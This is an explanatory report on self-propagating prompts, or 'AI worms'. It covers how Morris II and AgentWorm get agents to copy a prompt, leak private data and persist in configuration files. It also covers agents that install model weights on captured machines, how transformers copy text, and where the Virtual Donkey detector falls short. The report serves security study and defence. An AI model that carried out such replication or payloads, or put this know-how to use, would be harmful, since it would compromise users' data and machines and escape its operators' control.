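# The anatomy of a self-propagating prompt: replication, payload and transmission channel

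## What is a self-propagating prompt?

A self-propagating prompt is a piece of text, or sometimes an image, that causes an AI agent to reproduce it, do something its author wants and pass the copy to another agent, where the process can repeat. It is the language-model equivalent of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The best-known example is Morris II, a prompt that *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced. It spreads between email assistants and is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. While a conventional worm typically enters a machine through a software flaw, a self-propagating prompt consists of ordinary sentences and spreads because language models tend to follow instructions anywhere in their input.

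### How a message turns into an instruction

The text a language model reads to produce an output is called its context window. It includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files that the surrounding software adds. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and every token influences what it writes next, whatever its source. No reliable marker separates the user's words from a stranger's. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the attack it presents to this lack of separation.

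An agent is a language model connected to tools, data or messages, so that its output has effects beyond the text. The email assistants in Morris II are simple agents that read stored mail and draft messages. OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that Zhang and colleagues attacked, can do far more. People run it on their own machines, where it can execute shell commands, edit files, control a browser and post to more than 50 messaging platforms.

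Much of the text in an assistant's context window comes from retrieval, a search step that selects stored documents and adds them to the window. In an email assistant, an embedding algorithm first converts each stored email into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. When a new request arrives, the software converts it too and scores its similarity to every stored vector. The client that Cohen and colleagues built measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The software then adds the *k* highest-scoring emails to the window alongside the request. The user does not choose these emails and may never see which ones the software selected.

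Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from early attacks, in which the attacker typed the text into a chatbot, to indirect injection, which researchers demonstrated from 2023. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email and waits for someone else's agent to fetch it. One planted page can affect every user whose agent reads it, but it spreads no further. A self-propagating prompt is an indirect injection that also gets the agents that read it to reproduce it.

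### The three parts, and the takeover they depend on

Replication is the copying of the prompt into an agent's output or stored files. A host is an agent whose context window, memory or files hold a copy. The payload is the harmful action requested in the prompt besides its own copying. In the main Morris II experiment, the payload is collecting private details from other people's emails. The transmission channel is the route by which a copy enters another agent's context window. An attacker writes the requests for copying and for harm into the text, while the software around the model, such as a mail client or a group chat, mostly provides the channel. However, the AgentWorm text also contains an instruction about where and when to post.

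Researchers use the word "payload" loosely. Cohen and colleagues use it for the result of the harmful action, the list of private details. Zhang and colleagues use it both for the harmful command and for the whole text that the host writes into its files. In this report, it always means the requested action.

The three parts work only if the model treats the text as instructions to follow. An assistant drafting a reply about a meeting may have a stored email full of instructions in its window and use it only as background, or ignore it. Developers also train models to refuse requests that look harmful. The prompt therefore needs a takeover instruction, which gets the model to act on the rest. Cohen and colleagues call this the jailbreaking prompt, after the usual word for text that gets a model past its safety training. They liken it to privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited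 access to a computer system obtains an administrator's rights. They consider it the only part that is difficult for an attacker to write, and add that people share such texts freely in blogs and forums. The takeover instruction must also be included in each copy, because without it the next host would have no reason to comply with the request to copy.

It is less clear whether the takeover must be a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which other writers often conflate. They define injection as ending once the attacker's text is in the context window, and jailbreaking as the later step of getting the model to cross a boundary it would otherwise respect. They allow that injection alone may be enough when the attacker's instructions are ones the model would follow anyway. AgentWorm comes close to that case. Its messages present a change to the agent's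 configuration as routine setup, and the agent concludes through its own reasoning that the update is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues state that this is "not a conventional jailbreak".

So the takeover is better understood by its function than by its wording. Morris II uses a role-play framing, while AgentWorm uses an authoritative tone and follow-up messages if the target doesn't comply right away. The text's location also matters. Once the text is in a file that OpenClaw loads at every start as part of its operating rules, the software presents a stranger's words with the operator's authority.

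### One email through a full cycle

Suppose Ana's mail program has an assistant like the one Cohen and colleagues built. An attacker sends her an email containing a harmless paragraph followed by the takeover instruction, the request for private data and the instruction to copy. Her mail program stores the email and any replies in the database that the assistant searches, as it does with all her mail. Ana's assistant is now a host, although the model has not yet generated any text under the prompt's influence.

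Later, Ben writes to Ana about an unrelated matter, and she asks the software for a draft reply. The software searches for stored emails similar to Ben's. If the attacker's email is not among the closest matches, the draft is unaffected and the prompt stays in the database, where a later search may retrieve it. If the attacker's email is among them, the software puts it in the context window with the other matches, Ben's message and a standard request to use the old emails as context for the reply.

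The model follows the takeover instruction. It writes a normal answer to Ben, then adds a copy of the prompt and a list of private details from the other retrieved emails. Ana sends the draft, Ben's mail program files it, and his assistant becomes a new host. This passage from one host to another is called a hop. The cycle can also start when Ana writes first, because the assistant searches the same database when she gives it a subject line or a few sentences to expand.

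The attacker does nothing after sending the first email. The mail program sets the address and the model writes only the text, so the prompt has no control over whether the email goes to Ben. The private details go to whomever Ana is writing to and never to the attacker, which is why Cohen and colleagues describe the aim of this payload as embarrassing the users.

The cycle works only if the application accepts messages from outside, adds them to its database as they arrive, exchanges messages with other copies of the same application, and relies on retrieval when it writes those messages. Cohen and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as products that fit this description, but they tested the prompt only on their own software.

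Their paper describes the worm as "zero-click", meaning that the attack needs no action by the victim. This is fair in that Ana never has to open a link or attachment. But she does ask for the draft and send it, and a block of copied instructions at the foot of a short reply would be easy to notice. The experiment involved no human senders, and the test of repeated hops counted whatever the model produced as a sent email. An agent that posts messages by itself removes the human check, which is one reason AgentWorm is harder to defend against.

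### Four ways to divide the same cycle

Researchers divide this sequence differently, partly because they started from different systems. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied agents that keep notes, task lists and instructions in files. They call a file, memory entry or other stored item a persistent carrier if its content lasts between sessions and an agent will later read it again. The database entry in Ana's mailbox is an example. The table compares their scheme with the other three.

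| Role in the cycle | Cohen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zha and Wang | Brodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to follow the text | Jailbreaking prompt | Part of persistence | Part of the later read | Initial access, then privilege escalation |
| Remaining on the host | No part of the prompt; the retrieval database does it | Persistence | Tainted write | Persistence |
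| Causing harm | Malicious activity | Execution | High-risk action | Actions on objective |
| Reaching another agent | Replication instruction | Propagation | High-risk action | Lateral movement |

The rows match only roughly because the schemes divide different things. Cohen and colleagues divide the text of the attacker's email into passages, while Zhang and colleagues divide the course of an infection on one host. In the latter scheme, an agent counts as infected only if the text is stored in its core configuration, runs each time the agent starts, and is sent to other agents during normal conversation.

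Zha and Wang put events in order of time. In simplified notation, their pattern is

$$W(f,t_1) \prec R(f,t_2) \prec A(t_3).$$

Here *f* is a carrier, the *t*'s are moments in time and ≺ means "comes before". *W* is a write of attacker-influenced text into the carrier, *R* is a later read that brings the carrier's content back into a model's context window, and *A* is an action with serious consequences. On this account, a file is dangerous when a tainted write is followed by a read by a model that can still act, not merely because an agent can write to it or read from it. In Ana's case, the write happens when the mail program files the attacker's email, the read when Ben's message triggers the search, and the action when the model puts private details and a copy into the draft.

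The formula is useful for blocking the sequence, since breaking either link stops it. It is too coarse for analyzing payloads, because its last term covers both stealing data and sending a copy of the prompt, and a host may well do one without the other.

Brodt and colleagues have the widest scheme. They adapt the "kill chain", a security term for the stages of an attack, to what they call promptware, meaning any prompt that behaves like malware. Two of their seven stages have no row in the table. In reconnaissance, the injected text gets the model to examine its surroundings and work out what it could do there. Command and control is a standing connection through which the attacker can send new orders. Morris II uses neither, but Brodt and colleagues credit it with the other five stages. They do not claim that every attack fits the chain or that the borders between stages are sharp. One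 of AgentWorm's three payloads, for example, sets up a command and control connection, which their scheme treats as a separate stage.

Most promptware does not propagate itself. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and classified three as AI worms: Morris II; Prompt Infection, a 2024 demonstration in multi-agent systems; and AgentHopper, which spread through code repositories. They also recorded self-replication in a fourth, an attack on ChatGPT that they classified under enterprise tools. Their count of attacks that pass through four or more stages is uncertain, because the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15.

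### Text, programs and model weights

A self-propagating prompt is text that gets an AI model to copy it, such as an email that gets an assistant to repeat it. The prompt runs on whatever model the host already uses. The phrase "AI worm" covers these prompts, but also attacks that copy something quite different. In October 2026, CBS News used it in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* for AI models that would install themselves on household devices.

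Sometimes a host passes on a link or the name of a software package, and the next agent uses it to fetch the text. This is copying by reference, and two of AgentWorm's three routes work that way. The text that reaches the next agent's context window still consists of instructions in ordinary language.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built at the University of Toronto with outside partners, that copies a program. Its agent is a language model with tools for breaking into computers, plus software that plans each step and records what has failed. After the agent gains control of a machine, it copies its own program there, installs the other software the program needs and starts the copy as an independent agent. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, the program reached 20.4 machines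 on average. The agent chose its attacks as it went along and sometimes rewrote its own code to get round an obstacle, so the copies were not always identical.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The Toronto worm installs its program on every machine it captures. If the machine has a suitable graphics processor (GPU), the worm also installs a copy of its language model, including the weights. On smaller devices, the program sends its queries to a captured machine that has the model.

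*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can copy model weights. The agent breaks into a server through a flaw in a web application, obtains login details and sets up a running model there, along with a copy of its controlling software and its prompt. Although the prompt is copied too, no part of the attack depends on it persuading somebody else's model.

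Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes a possible worm that would run on cheap hardware. It would carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site, so the weights would become part of the malware. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, and they forecast that small models may be months away from managing the whole replication sequence. Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that GLM-5.2, the model that completed the sequence in the tests, has 744 billion parameters. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target instead of copying itself. Similarly, in some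 of the results of Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, instead of their own.

Which defences are relevant depends on what gets copied. A worm that relies on software flaws can no longer enter a machine through a flaw once the owner repairs it, although Guan and colleagues built theirs to look for another. Zha and Wang stress that a self-propagating prompt needs no such flaw, because the agent does only what its permissions already allow. But the prompt depends completely on the host's model, and a company that supplies that model to many hosts could in principle change how it behaves for all of them at once. Guan and colleagues note that no one has such central control over a worm that runs an openly available model on stolen machines.

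### The two main experiments

Most of the measurements of self-propagating prompts come from two papers, Morris II and AgentWorm. The Morris II paper first appeared in March 2024. Its current version focuses on retrieval and includes tests on models released later that year, so figures from different versions may come from different experiments.

The emails come from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random and took 100 emails for each, 50 sent and 50 received. They built a separate database for each employee from those emails and added the Morris II email. An assistant running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then performed three tasks, 1,000 times each: writing a new email from a subject line, expanding a draft, and replying to a received message. In separate tests, they varied the harmless opening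 paragraph of the attacker's email and the embedding algorithm.

To study repeated hops, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed each assistant's output to the next. Here they always placed the infected email in the context window, along with 9 to 99 others, so that a failed search could not break the chain. They ran the chain on Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a fixed window of ten emails. All four models date from 2024 and have long been superseded.

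In AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues ran several copies of an unmodified OpenClaw release from March 2026 on one physical machine, each with its own configuration, and connected them through a relay that stood in for chat platforms. OpenClaw keeps its operating rules in a text file called AGENTS.md and loads that file into the context window at the start of every session. The attack is meant to make the agent write the prompt into this file.

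The experiment combined three routes with three payloads. An infected agent could send its target a link to a web page, recommend a "skill" (an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace), or paste the instructions directly into the chat. The payloads gathered information about the host machine, wasted its computing resources, or fetched further instructions from an address the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials, testing each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models: Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and Nemotron-3-Super.

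A script infected the first agent and set up the web pages and packages. The agents handled everything after the first delivery. Each trial allowed up to three attempts at persuasion, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt, whereas a Morris II test consists of a single draft. A trial succeeded only if the prompt reached the configuration file, the payload ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent included the prompt in its answer to a harmless message. Each trial therefore covered one hop and the sending half of the next. Zhang and colleagues measured longer spread separately, in 90 chains of up to five hops.

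The two experiments also differ in what they accept as a copy. Cohen and colleagues count replication only when the output contains a verbatim copy of the original, and they note that this gives a lower bound, because an altered text may still work. Zhang and colleagues search the configuration file for characteristic keywords, so they also count functional copies, whose wording has changed but which still produce the same behaviour in the next host. A damaged copy could also pass the keyword search, but the later checks on whether the payload runs and the prompt goes out again would expose it.

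## How does a prompt get a model to reproduce it?

The Morris II email contains an instruction to write out a marked passage, and that passage includes all the instructions, including this one. If the model complies, its draft has everything the next assistant needs to do the same. Cohen and colleagues state this as a formal condition, which shows which parts of the text must carry over to the next assistant and which may change.

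### The Morris II condition

For a single draft, the condition is

$$G(pre_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, suf_1) \rightarrow pre_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_2 \,\|\, suf_2.$$

*G* is the language model, ‖ joins pieces of text end to end, and the arrow points from the model's input to its output. Both the input and the output contain the takeover instruction *j*, the request to replicate *r* and the request for harmful activity *m*. *pre* and *suf* are the harmless text before and after these instructions, and their subscripts differ because this text changes between input and output. Cohen and colleagues use "payload" to mean *p*₂, the result of the harmful activity.

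In Ana's reply to Ben, *pre*₂ is the normal answer to his message and *p*₂ is the list of private details from her other emails. The instructions have to survive the next hop, but the list does not, because Ben's assistant will compile a new one from Ben's mail. Without *r*, Ben's assistant may still leak his data, but the prompt goes no further. Without *m*, the prompt keeps spreading but does no other harm. Without *j*, Ben's assistant may treat the rest of the prompt as background and ignore it.

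The condition also lets the opening paragraph change. The attacker chose that paragraph to resemble the victims' mail so that the search would find the email. The copy in Ben's mailbox instead opens with whatever Ana's assistant wrote to him, so it may be easier or harder to find. Cohen and colleagues measured retrieval only with five preselected openings, such as the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, and their test of repeated hops involved no search for the infected email. It is therefore unknown how reliably a real search would find second-generation copies.

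A draft that meets the condition completes one hop at most. For the prompt to keep spreading, the output must work as the next input, so Cohen and colleagues add a second condition:

$$G^{\,n-1}(pre_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_1 \,\|\, suf_1) \rightarrow pre_n \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_n \,\|\, suf_n.$$

*G* with the exponent *n* − 1 means the model runs *n* − 1 times, each time on its previous output. If the first condition holds for every harmless text around the instructions, the second follows from it. The first output again has the three instructions with other text on either side, since *p*₂ can count as part of the text after them. The first condition therefore also applies to that output, and to the one after it. But a prompt that works only when it follows one particular paragraph could meet the first condition and fail at the second host.

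The notation simplifies the process in two ways. Between runs, the mail program adds other emails and a new request, so the next input is never just the last output. The model also chooses each token partly by chance, so it can produce a copy on one run and not on another. The arrow is therefore best read as "produces with some probability".

### Comparison with a quine

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file or receiving it as input. Putting the source code in quotation marks after a print command doesn't produce a quine, because the printed text lacks the print command and the quotation marks. Adding them to the quoted text doesn't help, because the program also gets longer and still contains something the quoted text lacks.

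A program that prints its own source usually has two parts, the code and a text version of that code stored as data. It prints the data twice, once plain to produce the code and once in quotation marks to produce the data. Together these make up the program's full text, even though the data describes only the code.

A self-propagating prompt does not need this construction because its text is already in the context window when the model begins to write. It only has to indicate which passage to copy. This is much like a program that opens its own source file and prints the contents, which programmers generally regard as cheating. It is one reason the replication instruction is easy to write and the takeover is the hard part for an attacker.

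Unlike a programming language's interpreter, which executes any valid code it receives, a model may decline to follow a prompt. But a model can follow an instruction with a misspelt or substituted word, whereas one wrong character usually stops a quine from working. A prompt can therefore keep replicating after errors that would break a quine, and its wording can change over a chain of copies.

Quines and self-propagating prompts both use the same text as instructions and as data. The model follows the prompt's instructions and also copies its text. For an email assistant, only following the instructions is clearly abnormal, because quoting earlier messages is part of its ordinary work.

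### How a transformer copies from its context window

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together repeat sequences from earlier in the text.

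Suppose the context window contains the phrase "platform nine closes at noon" and the model has just written "platform" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's representation, so the representation of "nine" includes the fact that "platform" came before it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current one. Here that position is "nine", so the head raises the probability that the model writes "nine" next. Once the model has written "nine", the same process makes "closes" more likely, and so on through the phrase. Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

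The process needs two layers because "nine" and the second "platform" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The rule also works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model can therefore copy text that was not in its training data, including an attacker's. On this account, the replication instruction mainly has to start the copying and specify where it ends, because each token of the passage leads to the next.

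The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced how much the model benefited from earlier text. In large models, the evidence for the heads' wider role was mostly correlational. The experiments used ordinary or random text, so applying their results to self-propagating prompts is an inference from how models copy in general.

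In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second set of heads that copies meaning. These concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word, while the token induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described copy one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to copy lists of words, translate them or replace them with synonyms. They then disabled one set of heads by replacing its output with an average value.

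Without the token heads, the models could no longer copy nonsense, but they could still translate. Removing the concept heads made them worse at translation and synonyms but didn't affect verbatim copying. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either change, because either set of heads could do it. The separation was clear in three of the models and less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Feucht and colleagues also asked models to copy whole sentences after disabling their main token heads. With 32 of these heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased, keeping the meaning but dropping some words and moving others. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop more compactly, in a form that was meant to do the same job. Token heads are thus suited to copying text word for word, and concept heads to copying what it means or does. An attack prompt is meaningful text, so a model can use both. However,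 the paraphrasing appeared only in deliberately damaged models, and an intact model may reword a text for other reasons, such as an instruction to summarise.

Copying also depends on the type of model. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings. It contrasts transformers with state space models, which compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory and so cannot reproduce a text too long to fit. By this reasoning, an assistant built on a pure state space model should be worse at reproducing a long prompt, though nobody appears to have tried the attack on one.

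### How accurate is the copying?

The proof by Jelassi and colleagues shows what a transformer can do in principle, but even recent models make mistakes when copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of only two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long, and to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

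Wen and colleagues also tested repetitive strings. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000, then changed some symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. This would be expected if the models find their place partly by matching the last few tokens, as induction heads do, because the match is ambiguous when the same tokens occur in many places. A model that tracked its exact position would not have this problem, but standard transformers are better at looking back a fixed distance than a distance that depends on the length of the text. Wen and colleagues observed both token matching and position tracking inside a small model they had trained. For the commercial models, they inferred the mixture from the pattern of errors.

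They chose strings that are hard to reproduce. The Morris II prompt is under 200 words of ordinary prose and repeats few phrases, so it should be relatively easy. A context window containing two slightly different versions of the same prompt would be harder, because the same words would have two possible continuations. This could happen in a long email thread, but none of these experiments tested it.

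Models also make errors when copying more realistic texts. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, had models reproduce clauses from contracts, passages from medical papers, pieces of code and random strings that looked like security keys. They always took the model's most probable token, so the output didn't depend on chance. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B copied the text exactly in 45%, 60% and 50% of cases on average. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 56% of cases on the contracts.

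Some of these errors occurred in the middle of a passage, as when a model changed a capital P to lowercase inside a key. Others occurred at the end, where a model continued past the right place or stopped too soon. In both kinds of error, the correct token and its strongest competitor had nearly equal scores. At most other positions, the correct token scored much higher than any competitor.

The contract task required the model to find the right clause and put it into a particular data format as well as copy it, so the results don't show that an attack prompt fails half the time. After extra training on the task, Qwen3-4B went from 6% to 90% on contracts, but only from 54% to 56% on random strings. The low initial score on contracts therefore seems to have come largely from misjudging what to copy and how to present it. The Morris II prompt marks its own beginning and end, so the model doesn't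 have to make that judgement. This may be why Cohen and colleagues, using an older model, found an identical copy along with private data in more than 90% of drafts over the first ten hops.

Removing the ability to copy would not be a practical defence, because lawyers and programmers need exact quotations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues built an add-on that checks each token of a copied passage, and it raised the average score of the three smaller models from 52% to 70%. A model with the add-on would presumably also reproduce an attacker's text more faithfully.

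### Three ways of making a copy

So far, copying has meant that a model writes the whole text out again. A host can also pass on a reference to the text, or a program can store the text and load it later. The model does much more of the work in some of these methods than in others.

| Way of copying | What the model must do | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the text again | Find the passage, write each token and stop at the end | Delivers the output | A draft by Ana's assistant |
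| Passing a reference | Write a link or package name correctly | Fetches the text when the next agent asks for it | AgentWorm's links and skills |
| Storing the text for reloading | Write it to a file once, or nothing at all | Puts the stored text into later context windows | Ana's mail database, OpenClaw's AGENTS.md |

Generating the text again is the most demanding way for a model to reproduce it, and errors can be passed on because each new host copies from the previous host's version. When an AgentWorm host pastes its instructions into a chat, the sender's model writes them into a message and the target's model then writes them into the target's configuration file, so the text goes through a model twice in each hop. Zhang and colleagues expected paraphrasing on this route and built in error correction. The infected agent asks the target to show the updated file, compares it word by word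 with the intended text and sends corrections if they differ.

With a reference, the model has to reproduce only a short string. It has less room for error, though, because a link with a wrong character usually leads nowhere, while a model can still follow an instruction with a wrong word in it. The next agent must also be able to fetch the page or package, and decide to do so. Errors do not build up from host to host, because every host obtains the text from the same original. But once someone removes the page or package, no new agent can fetch the text.

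A prompt can be stored without any action by the model. When the attacker's email arrives, Ana's mail program saves an exact copy before the assistant writes anything. An OpenClaw agent does have to write the prompt into AGENTS.md, but the software then loads that file at every start, and the text stays the same unless someone edits it. Unless the agents share storage, a stored prompt needs one of the other two methods to reach another host.

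Both attacks combine these methods. In Morris II, Ana's model generates the text and Ben's mail program stores it. In AgentWorm, the text arrives in a message or through a reference, and the target then stores it. A safeguard that makes models less likely to repeat instructions would affect the drafts and the pasted messages, but not a mail program that stores every incoming message.

### What counts as a copy?

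The stored email is identical to the one that arrived, so it is clearly a copy. For model-generated text, researchers have to decide how much change to allow. Cohen and colleagues accept only a verbatim copy of *j*, *r* and *m*, so a draft with a single changed comma scores 0. The Python loop that Llama-3-8b rewrote would also score 0, although the new version was meant to do the same thing, which shows why they call their figure a lower bound.

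The lower bound applies to the share of drafts that contain a working prompt, not to the number of new infections, because an identical copy may never come up in a mailbox search or may reach an assistant whose model ignores it.

The AgentWorm test is closer to a test of function, because the payload must also run and the agent must pass the prompt on. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the payload ran by looking for a file it leaves on the disk. Their criterion for passing the prompt on depends on the route. An agent infected through a link is supposed to share the link, and one infected through a skill is supposed to recommend the skill. A successful answer on those routes therefore need not contain the text of the prompt.

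A full test of whether a copy works would give it to a fresh agent and check whether that agent acts on it and passes it on. Chain experiments come close, because each host works with what the previous one produced, but they are slower and more expensive than comparing strings. The Morris II and AgentWorm tests accept different things as a copy, so comparing their single-hop success rates directly would be misleading.

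### The trace that copying leaves

When a model reproduces the prompt, the same long passage appears in both its input and its output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with every email in the context window and warns the user if the draft repeats too much of one of them. It needs no second language model, so it adds little cost or delay.

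The detector uses three standard measures of overlap between texts. BLEU counts short word sequences that both texts share, METEOR also gives credit for partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. For each measure, the detector keeps the score of the most similar email. A simple statistical classifier then turns the three scores into a probability that the draft contains a worm.

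Cohen and colleagues produced 10,000 drafts from the mail of 100 Enron employees. Half of the drafts were produced with the attack email in the context window. They trained the classifier on 70% of the drafts and tested it on the rest. It caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the harmless drafts. If one draft in a thousand contained a worm, about fifteen of every sixteen warnings would be false.

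The figure of 1.5% also depends on a threshold adjusted to catch every worm in that test. Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with three other payloads, with 20 other takeover instructions, and with Hillary Clinton's published emails in place of Enron's. They describe the detector as robust on such unfamiliar data. The results for the version with all three measures are more mixed:

| Test data | Worms caught at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold | False alarms when every worm is caught |
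|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: writing like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Other takeover instructions | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector works well on everything except the Clinton emails. If it had to catch every worm, it would flag between about half and nearly nine-tenths of harmless drafts in four of the five new tests. The last column may make the detector look worse than it is, though, because Cohen and colleagues labelled a draft as a worm whenever the attack email was in the window, whether or not the model had copied it. Some of the drafts that the detector "missed" may therefore have contained no copy.

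A more serious limitation is that none of these prompts was designed to evade the detector. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the prompt around it. They present the detector as a way to make attacks harder and do not claim that it prevents worms. Because it measures shared wording, it should have more difficulty detecting a functional copy than a verbatim one. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that models reword AgentWorm's pasted instructions when regenerating them, which makes the instructions harder to find by searching for an exact string.

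The other two ways of copying leave much less for this detector to find. A host that passes on a link repeats only one short string from its input, and ordinary messages often repeat links too. When a mail program stores an incoming email, the model has produced no output, so the detector has nothing to compare. Even a perfect detector of this kind would leave the attacker's email in Ana's mailbox, where any later search could bring it back into the context window.

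## Why does the same prompt get copied on one run and not on another?

If Ana asks for the same draft twice, her assistant may copy the attacker's prompt the first time and leave it out the second, even though nothing in her mailbox has changed. The usual reason is stochastic decoding, in which the software running the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A verbatim copy requires a long series of these picks to all be correct.

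### From scores to a chosen token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be negative and do not add up to one, so the software turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, an adjustable setting. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as likely.

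In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. For simplicity, they treat each action as a single token, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
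| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It assigns each token a stretch of that range equal in length to the token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At a temperature of 1, this agent escalates the case in about one run in five, although looking up the order is three times as likely.

The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes its whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, the same input and exactly the same arithmetic, a model produces the same text again. Sampling therefore looks random to Ana, but a researcher who controls the machine can replay it.

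Software can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total reaches at least *p*, then rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *p* set to 0.8 and a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, which is below 0.8, so escalation is kept too, bringing the total to 0.839. The agent can no longer deny the request at this step, and after rescaling it looks up the order with probability 0.76 or escalates with probability 0.24.

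### The probability of a verbatim copy

Suppose a model has started to reproduce a prompt with the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and *c* is everything in the context window up to that point, including the original prompt. The copy is verbatim only if every token is correct, so its probability is

$$P(\text{copy}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given that all the earlier ones were correct, so the product doesn't assume that the tokens are independent.

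Researchers use the same product to measure how easily a model reproduces passages from its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of 0.9, so the model would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Researchers get these probabilities from a single pass over the known text, without generating anything. They could measure the copying of an attack prompt in the same way on any model with public weights, whereas the Morris II and AgentWorm experiments estimate the success rate by counting successes over many runs.

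Copying from the context window should be much more reliable than 0.9 per token, because the model can match text that is already there. Suppose a prompt is 150 tokens long and the correct token leads a single rival by 5 logits at every position. At temperature $T$, the model samples each correct token with probability $1/(1+e^{-5/T})$, and it copies the whole prompt with that probability raised to the power of 150.

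| Temperature | Each token correct | Whole copy correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.9992 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.9933 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.9656 | 0.5% |

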